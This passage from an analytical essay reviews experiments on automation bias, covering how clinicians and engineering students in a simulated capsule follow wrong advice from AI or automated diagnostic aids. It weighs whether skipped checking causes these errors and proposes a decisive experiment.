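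Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Rating a mammogram requires looking at the raw data, so inexperience and a failure to look at the evidence can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

The fall somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the starting figures. Some of the wrong ratings may also have been the radiologists' own mistakes rather than ones the product suggested. Still, 10 correct suggestions in a row gave little reason to trust the product. By the simple rule used earlier for short records, they imply a failure rate of about 8%, but the actual rate over the next 40 suggestions was 30%.

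Measuring the effect of wrong advice requires a comparison group that does not see it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment with such a group. Some physicians saw an AI's diagnostic suggestions during simulated consultations, while for others the AI produced suggestions that were kept hidden. When physicians could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But the diagnosis also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where it was hidden.

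The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19). The wrong suggestions may well have misled some physicians, but a doctor and a computer can independently make the same mistake about the same patient. Counting every match as a commission error would have attributed 57% of these diagnoses to over-reliance, when perhaps 40% would have been wrong in the same way without the AI. This problem was much smaller in the Berlin study, because only one of its 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the critical fault.

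*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* provides a different check because it counts responses to both right and wrong advice. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected or left unanswered 112 of 680 right ones (16%). In the signal detection terms used earlier, the sensitivity d′ and the threshold t are both about 1. This low sensitivity means the participants could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones, perhaps because they read the cases inattentively or because the cases were hard.

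The threshold was also too high for this aid. More than half of its recommendations were wrong, so the participants would have made the fewest mistakes with a threshold of about 0.4. They may have had no way of knowing that, and a real aid that was wrong this often would soon be withdrawn. Even so, the result contrasts with Skitka's flight task, where students rejected the aid too readily for their level of sensitivity.

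### Whether the clinicians had looked

To compare clinicians with the Berlin students, we'd need to know how many clinicians given wrong advice inspected the evidence against it, and what share of those followed the advice anyway. That share is hard to find in clinical research because counts of accepted advice combine people who ignored the evidence with people who studied it.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded the process directly. Their 56 participants, who ranged from medical students on clinical placements to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI recommendation appeared beside each image and was right in 18 cases and wrong in six. The participants were not told how accurate it was. Half of them could also click "View evidence"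 to open a card that named a region of the image to check and the signs to look for there.

Han and colleagues tracked how often participants' eyes moved between the recommendation and the X-ray, and how long they looked at the X-ray. When the AI was wrong, participants who had the cards available moved between the two more often and looked at the X-ray longer than those without them. They may also have been less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking, though the researchers treated this finding as exploratory.

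These results are good evidence that giving people a way into the raw data can encourage them to look at it. They are little evidence of what people took in, because the researchers treated the whole X-ray as one region. A participant who studied the heart and one who studied the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid usually collects, would have the same record. Nearly everyone will look at the image to some extent on a task like this.

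The longer looks may be a result of noticing an error rather than the cause, as with the capsule students who slowed down. The wrong recommendations also appeared on the same six images for everyone. Han and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty, but comparing right and wrong advice still partly means comparing different images. The comparison between people with and without the cards is safer because both groups saw the same images.

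The records can be even weaker when the AI writes text instead of judging an image. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI to draft clinical notes, respondents reported checking about 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less completely, and those who had seen errors reported checking more. But people may not remember their own checking well, and the survey could not distinguish careless users from experienced ones who concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong. A log showing that a clinician had opened the patient's record would be better evidence than a survey answer, but it would have the same limits as a click on the flow meter.

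### Clinicians who had the right answer first

Researchers can also test whether people have taken in the evidence by asking for their judgement before showing them the advice. If they answer correctly, they have presumably learned enough from the raw data to contradict a wrong recommendation. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the inside of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis.

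Over 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. Only 13 of these changes could be commission errors. In the other 33 cases, the clinician's original diagnosis matched the AI's, so the AI was also right and the clinician cannot have gone wrong by following it.

The study's figures make it possible to work out roughly how often this could have happened:

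1. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of those acceptances were right.
2. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of these.
3. Some of those 33 might have been new diagnoses that the clinician thought of after seeing the advice. But clinicians corrected only 384 initial errors in the whole study, and the 379 right acceptances account for all but five of them. So at least 28 of the 33 were cases in which the clinician had the right diagnosis from the start and kept it.
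4. Clinicians therefore had the right diagnosis and faced a wrong recommendation in between 41 and 46 cases. In 13 of them, they ended up with a wrong diagnosis.

That is between 28% and 32%. A few of the 13 may have switched to a third diagnosis instead of the AI's, so the share who followed the wrong advice could be a little lower.

Lost attention is a much weaker explanation here than in the nitrogen case. The clinicians had interpreted the image correctly before the AI could influence what they saw, so they are unlikely to have failed to process the evidence. They seem to have given up their own reading because the AI disagreed, as discounting predicts. However, some of the correct first diagnoses may have been guesses, and a clinician who isn't sure has good reason to defer to the AI.

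When a clinician and the AI disagreed, the AI was right at least 76% of the time (379 of 499 cases), so accepting the AI's diagnosis was usually the better choice. A clinician who knew this and had no strong view about the image should have accepted it, even though that would sometimes have meant abandoning a correct diagnosis. The otology professors, who presumably had the best grounds for confidence in their own judgment, accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

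The ear study doesn't show how people behave when the advice comes first, as it did in the capsule study. Clinicians who have already committed to a diagnosis may defend it, whereas those who start from the AI's answer may see the image in light of it. Because the ear study asked for a diagnosis before giving the advice, its design detects discounting well but can easily miss advice that changes what people see.

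## Whether lost attention causes the errors or only accompanies them

Clinicians in the ear study gave up correct diagnoses, and students in the capsule opened every necessary reading and still confirmed a wrong one. Cases like these suggest an argument that neglecting to check isn't what makes people follow wrong advice:

1. If incomplete checking caused commission errors, people who checked completely would not make them.
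2. Some people check completely and make them anyway.
3. So incomplete checking does not cause commission errors. It only accompanies whatever does.

People also make commission errors when they haven't lost attention, but this doesn't rule out lost attention as a cause, because the errors can have more than one cause.

People can therefore make a commission error even after a complete check. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people follow wrong advice only because they haven't looked. A particular student may still have erred because he skipped a reading, for example by never opening the flow meter that would have shown a low nitrogen flow.

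The argument also concerns only overt attention. A student who opened every reading may have processed none of them, so lost covert attention could still have caused the error. Showing that covert attention doesn't matter either would require people who took in the contradiction and followed the advice anyway. There was one such student in the capsule and up to 13 such cases in the ear study.

### The most that complete checks could have prevented

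If the capsule program had blocked every repair order until the student had opened all the necessary readings, it could have prevented at most 7 of the 18 errors in the three-aid experiment (39%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 61%), because only those 7 followed an incomplete check. In the recall experiment, it could have prevented at most 6 of 11 errors (55%, from 28% to 79%). Bahner and colleagues' students checked much less, and the rule could have prevented at most 13 or 14 of their 17 errors.

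These limits would be reached only if every student who skipped something rejected the diagnosis after a full check. That is optimistic, because at least 31% of the complete checkers in the three-aid experiment followed the wrong diagnosis. At that rate, the rule would have prevented the error in about five of the seven students. It might well have prevented fewer, since people who skip readings may also be the most inclined to agree with the aid.

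The limits also assume that the rule would not change how the complete checkers behave. A program that requires every reading might lead students to take the check more seriously, which could prevent some of the other errors too, but it might equally lead them to click through the readings quickly.

### The number that nobody has published

The argument would be better if it claimed that people who complete the check err as often as everyone else, rather than that they never err. Completing the check would then seem to make no difference. Manzey and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that commission errors in the three-aid experiment occurred regardless of how many readings students had checked.

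To test the claim, we need the error rate among complete checkers and the error rate among incomplete checkers. Everything depends on how many of the 24 students who caught the error had checked completely, which the researchers did not publish:

| Incomplete checkers among the 24 who caught the error | Error rate after an incomplete check | Error rate after a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
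| 4 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| 9 | 7 of 16 (44%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| 15 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The same 18 errors could therefore mean that complete checks gave a lot of protection, none at all, or less than none.

Our rough guess is that the second row is the right one. While the aid was working, students carried out 93.5% of the necessary steps. No fault required more than four steps, so an incomplete check missed at least a quarter of them, and at most 26% of the checks can have been incomplete. If students checked the critical fault in the same way, at most about 11 of the 42 checked it incompletely. Incomplete checkers would then have erred nearly twice as often as complete checkers, although with so few students chance could easily produce a gap of that size (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.16).

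In the recall experiment, students in the long sessions opened about 95% of the necessary readings, so by the same estimate at most 19 of the 88 students checked incompletely. Six of those 19 erred (32%), compared with 5 of the other 69 (7%). For the two rates to be equal, 42 of the 77 students who caught the error would need to have skipped a necessary reading, which is hard to believe given how thoroughly they checked.

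These estimates could be wrong because a student who saw the low nitrogen flow could have rejected the diagnosis without opening anything else. The score would count that student as an incomplete checker who caught the error. If many students did this, the correct row would be further down the table.

Near-perfect checking also makes even a strong relationship between checking and errors hard to detect, because too few people skip a reading to allow a comparison. The relationship was clear where checking varied more, as among Bahner and colleagues' students and the 16 rested students mentioned earlier. The lack of a significant difference in the three-aid experiment is therefore weak evidence that checking doesn't matter.

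Even a strong relationship wouldn't prove that skipping readings *causes* errors, though, and this is where the by-product view is at its best.

### How looking less could be a by-product

On the by-product view, something else makes people accept the aid's answer, and the same thing makes them look less. There are at least two ways this could happen, and two rival accounts on which lost attention really is the cause. They make different predictions about what would happen if the program forced every reading open:

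- **Skipping causes the error.** Trust leads the student to skip readings, and the student confirms the diagnosis because nothing on the screen contradicts it. Forcing the readings open would prevent most errors.
- **Trust causes both.** Trust leads the student to skip readings and also, separately, to give the aid more weight than the gauges. A student forced to look would see the low flow, override it and confirm. Errors would stay about as common.
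- **Acceptance comes first.** The student believes the diagnosis as soon as it appears and stops looking because the matter seems settled. A student forced to look would click through the remaining readings with their mind made up. A very odd number might change a few minds, but most errors would remain.
- **Shallow reading causes the error.** Trust leads students to think less about the readings, so some skip them and others open them mechanically. Forcing the readings open would turn the first group into the second, and most errors would remain.

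On the last account, lost attention causes the errors, but forcing people to look at the information would not reduce them. So if somebody ran the experiment and errors didn't fall, this would show that skipping the information wasn't the main problem, but not that lost attention was only a by-product.

There is some evidence that how readily people accept an aid's suggestion affects how long they spend checking it. In the three-aid experiment, all three aids supported diagnosis in the same way, so there was no obvious reason for diagnosis times to differ. But students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds on average to order the correct repair, while the other two groups took about 28. Manzey and colleagues had not expected this, and they concluded that these students accepted the aid's suggestion more quickly. They only had to confirm it, and the easier it was to agree, the less time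 students spent checking.

The same comparison is the only one in the capsule experiments that lowered checking by random assignment. The students with the most automated aid checked complex faults less thoroughly, but 5 of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 13 of 28 in the other two groups. Less checking did not bring more errors, as the by-product view predicts. However, these students mostly skipped the extra interventions for the hardest faults and still opened the readings, so they may have checked the misdiagnosed fault as thoroughly as the other groups did.

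Manzey and colleagues also note that, among students who had never seen the aid fail, almost all neglected some checking but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. They take this to suggest that some people are more prone to these errors than others. If so, skipping a reading now and then is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commission error, though it could still raise the risk.

The students who skipped the decisive reading are harder to explain on the by-product view, which implies that they would have confirmed the diagnosis even if they had seen the reading. Some would have, since some complete checkers did. But most complete checkers in both experiments rejected the diagnosis, so some of the skippers would have rejected it too, unless they were very different from the complete checkers.

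The four accounts can also each be true of different people. Eleven students can make the same error for several reasons, so a finding about what causes "the errors" applies to most of them, not necessarily all.

### What an earlier failure changed

Letting students see the aid make a mistake was the most successful intervention in the capsule experiments. In the recall experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start followed the wrong one at the end (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no failure (20.4%). Manzey and colleagues' chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with counts this small, gives about 0.05.

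Students who had seen a failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings rather than 92.0%. It is tempting to put these two results together and conclude that more checking led to fewer errors. But the checking figures come only from the two groups with long sessions, while the error figures come from all four groups. Separating the groups gives a less tidy picture:

| Correct diagnoses just before the critical one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
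|---|---|---|
| 5 (checking not reported) | 6 of 22 erred | 0 of 22 erred |
| 20 (checking 92.0% and 97.4%) | 3 of 22 erred | 2 of 22 erred |

Nearly all the drop in errors happened in the short sessions, for which the researchers published no comparison of checking. In the long sessions, where checking is known to have differed, there was one fewer error. With 11 errors in total, chance could easily produce this split, so it doesn't show that the failure worked differently in the two kinds of session. But the experiment also doesn't show that the same students both checked more and made clearly fewer errors.

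The extra checking probably explains at most a third of the fall in errors. At four steps per fault, the difference between 92.0% and 97.4% means that at most about 22 more students in every hundred completed the check. By the estimate above, the risk of error was 32% with an incomplete check and 7% with a complete one. If that whole difference in risk were due to the check itself, 22 more complete checks would prevent five or six errors, but the actual fall was 16 per hundred. The checking could explain more than a third if the students who skipped readings were at much higher risk than the estimate suggests.

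The rest could be luck, or it could come from something else that the failure changed, most obviously trust. Reichenbach and colleagues found that, in the long sessions, trust was still visibly lower five correct diagnoses after the early failure. It then climbed but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Students who met the critical diagnosis after only five correct ones were presumably still wary, and none followed it. After 20, when trust had mostly recovered, two did. Checking stayed high throughout, so the errors followed trust more closely than they followed checking, as the by-product view predicts.

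Two errors are very little evidence, though, and the results from students who had seen no failure suggest the opposite. Their trust rose over the long session, but they erred half as often after 20 correct diagnoses as after five.

Besides lowering trust, an early failure lets a student practise rejecting a diagnosis and shows what a contradiction looks like in this system. That alone could help the student recognise the next one, even if they trusted and checked the aid as much as before. Students who had seen a failure took more readings, but this doesn't seem to have slowed them, because the long-session groups did not differ significantly in the time from alarm to repair order. The total time therefore gives no evidence that they also thought harder about each reading.

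### Failures during training

Manzey and colleagues report that in the group's earlier experiments, students who had never experienced a failure of the aid, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In one of these experiments, with 24 students, exposing students to the aid's rare failures during training made them check significantly more, though still not always completely.

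That experiment is good evidence that a failure in training changes how people look. It had little chance of showing whether such a failure also changes how often they err, because only about five of the 24 students followed the wrong diagnosis. With 12 students in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had fallen in the same group.

The kind of failure also matters. In the other training experiment, where the aid had missed faults instead of misdiagnosing them, students became no more careful about its diagnoses. This is hard to explain if a single level of trust governs everything a person does with an aid. It is easier to explain if the errors come from skipping or shallow reading, because a student can easily learn to watch for missed alarms without learning to read a flow meter more closely.

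### Accountability

Researchers have also tried holding people accountable for their decisions. This helps with the causal question because it gives people a reason to be careful without a new reason to doubt the aid. If accountability lowers both skipped checks and errors, then distrust isn't the only way to reduce them.

The results conflict. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on selecting job applicants, these participants verified the aid's output more and showed less automation bias.

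In the cockpit study with the false fire warning, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly affect their performance. In analyses they ran afterwards, performance was related to whether pilots *felt* accountable. But they did not assign that feeling at random, so conscientiousness could explain the relationship. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable, check the instruments and be hard to mislead, even if neither the feeling nor the checking protects them.

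Perhaps airline pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter can add little. *Check the box!* makes a similar point about laboratory participants, who generally expect someone to evaluate them. It also cites research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable for the result. Accountability for the process is closer to an instruction to check, so this finding would fit the idea that accountability works by making people check more. But accountable people may also read more closely or demand better evidence before they agree, and we could not tell from fewer errors which of these had changed.

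### More checking without better decisions

The personnel experiment in *Check the box!* tested accountability again, along with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and the participant chose the best five. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

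One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

The legal responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choice of applicants, although the group given it reported feeling more responsible. The warning about errors increased checking. For the first job, participants who read it opened about 15 of the detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent about twice as long reading the applicants' interviews with a chatbot (32 seconds versus 15). But they did not choose significantly better applicants.

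Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose better (r = 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second), but an intervention that increased checking didn't improve decisions. The by-product view seems to predict this pattern, because it holds that being careful leads people both to check more and to choose better, so making careless people check more wouldn't make them careful.

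However, the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If the whole correlation for the first job were causal, each extra page would add about 0.036 correct applicants, so seven extra pages would raise the average score by about 0.25 out of five. The warned group scored 0.29 higher (4.39 against 4.10). With about 30 people in each group, the uncertainty on that difference is roughly ±0.4, so the result is compatible with checking having its full effect or none. For the second job, the warned group scored 0.07 lower, which is also compatible with either.

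The average score was also above four out of five in every group, so there was little room to improve. The mistakes here are not all commission errors, since a participant could choose a poor applicant whom the dashboard had not overrated.

The researchers also varied the dashboard, showing some participants a single matching score for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the overview (106 seconds versus 181 for the first job) but checked the deeper pages just as much and chose equally well. Time on a page evidently depends partly on how much there is to read.

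### Prompts and explanations

Prompting people to verify is the most direct attempt to get them to look, but it did not significantly reduce commission errors in Skitka's flight task. If the prompts made students look at the gauges, this result is good evidence that failing to look did not cause the errors, but nobody recorded whether they looked.

An intervention meant to change checking can show the effect of checking only if someone confirms that checking changed. The personnel experiment meets this condition for its warning, and the recall experiment meets it for half of its students.

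The training about over-reliance helped, but it could have done so by getting students to check the gauges, read them more closely or be less willing to defer. Its success therefore fits all four accounts of the errors.

### Tired students who were more careful

If errors simply increased as attention ran low, exhausted people should make more of them. In another capsule experiment from the Berlin laboratory, 32 engineering students worked with an aid once during the day and once between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave the wrong diagnosis in each student's second session, so half of the students received it while rested and half while tired.

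At night, the students rated themselves much sleepier and reacted more slowly on a test of alertness. But they were more careful with the aid than rested students and less prone to automation bias. They seem to have put the diagnosis, which they saw as their main job, ahead of the side tasks, where their performance declined.

A person can have less attention available and still give more of it to checking. Commission errors depend on how people allocate their attention, which depends on what they think needs it. This is a problem for accounts that attribute the errors solely to a lack of mental capacity, but not for Parasuraman and Manzey's, which describes people moving attention away from an aid they trust.

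The result also fits the idea that checking prevents errors, because the tired students checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers had considered that tired people might be more cautious, citing studies in which sleep loss made people less willing to take risks. Caution could make a student open more readings and, separately, hesitate to confirm a diagnosis that looked odd. Sleep loss therefore has the same drawback as an early failure, because it may change both checking and judgement.

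### Looking before the advice arrives

All these interventions leave people free to skip the data. A more forceful one withholds the advice until they have judged the data themselves. If commission errors happen because people accept the advice and then lose interest in the data, this should prevent most of them, because people would have no advice to accept at that point.

In the 2026 ear study, clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. Those who had the right diagnosis still switched to a wrong one in 28% to 32% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. It's hard to attribute those errors to early acceptance of the advice. But the study had no group that saw the advice at the start, so it can't show how many errors the delay prevented.

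*Check the box!* (Langer and colleagues, 2021) describes a personnel selection experiment that compared showing decision makers an automated ranking before or after they studied the applicants. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable. This suggests that an early recommendation changes how people experience the task, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they would have caught a wrong ranking.

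The evidence cards in the chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues are a gentler way to get people to look more. An exploratory finding suggests that the cards also made people less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking it.

### An experiment that would decide

The interventions that changed errors probably changed several things at once, and the ones that changed only checking were too small to show an effect on errors. A decisive experiment would need to control what participants look at, record what they read, and vary their trust independently of both. The capsule program could do this with modest changes.

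Students would train as before, and the researchers would then assign them at random to one of three rules for checking:

1. They check as they like.
2. They have to open every necessary reading before the program accepts a repair order.
3. They have to open every necessary reading and type in its value.

The last rule records what students read before they decide, so hindsight can't distort the record. It also forces them to process the number, so comparing it with the second rule separates the effect of opening a reading from the effect of taking it in. The rule would have to apply to every fault so that students couldn't guess that one was special.

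Within each group, half of the students would see the aid fail early in the session and half would not. Under the second and third rules, everyone opens the same readings, so an early failure could not reduce errors by making students open more of them. Any remaining benefit would have to come from how students read or weighed the numbers. A further group could receive the diagnosis only after opening the readings, to test whether accepting it early causes the errors. A group without an aid would show how often students misdiagnose the fault unassisted.

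The four accounts of the errors would then predict different results:

| Change | Skipping causes the error | Trust causes both | Acceptance comes first | Shallow reading causes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force every reading open | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Also make students type the values | No further fall | Little change | Perhaps some fall | Large fall |
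| Show the diagnosis only after the readings | Large fall | Little change | Large fall | Fall, if students read more closely without an answer in front of them |
| Lower trust while everyone opens the same readings | Little change | Large fall | Large fall | Fall, if distrust makes students read more closely |

If students typed "far below standard" and then confirmed a diagnosis that required a normal flow, inattention would be a poor explanation. The researchers would still have to ask the students what they thought the number meant, to learn whether they had discounted it or misunderstood it.

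The obstacle is the size of the experiment. At best, forced opening could have cut the error rate in the three-aid experiment from 18 of 42 to 11 of 42 (43% to 26%). Researchers would need about 125 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Four groups would require about 500 students, each trained over several days, and at €70 each the payments alone would come to €35,000.

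The experiment would need far fewer participants in a setting where people skip a lot. Among Bahner and colleagues' students, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, and most of them had skipped something. If forced opening prevented only half of the errors it could have prevented there, about 45 students in each group would be enough to detect the effect. That version could establish whether skipping causes errors. It would reveal less about the 19 or 20 people who opened everything, because forced opening cannot prevent errors like theirs. Researchers would need the typed values to study those errors.
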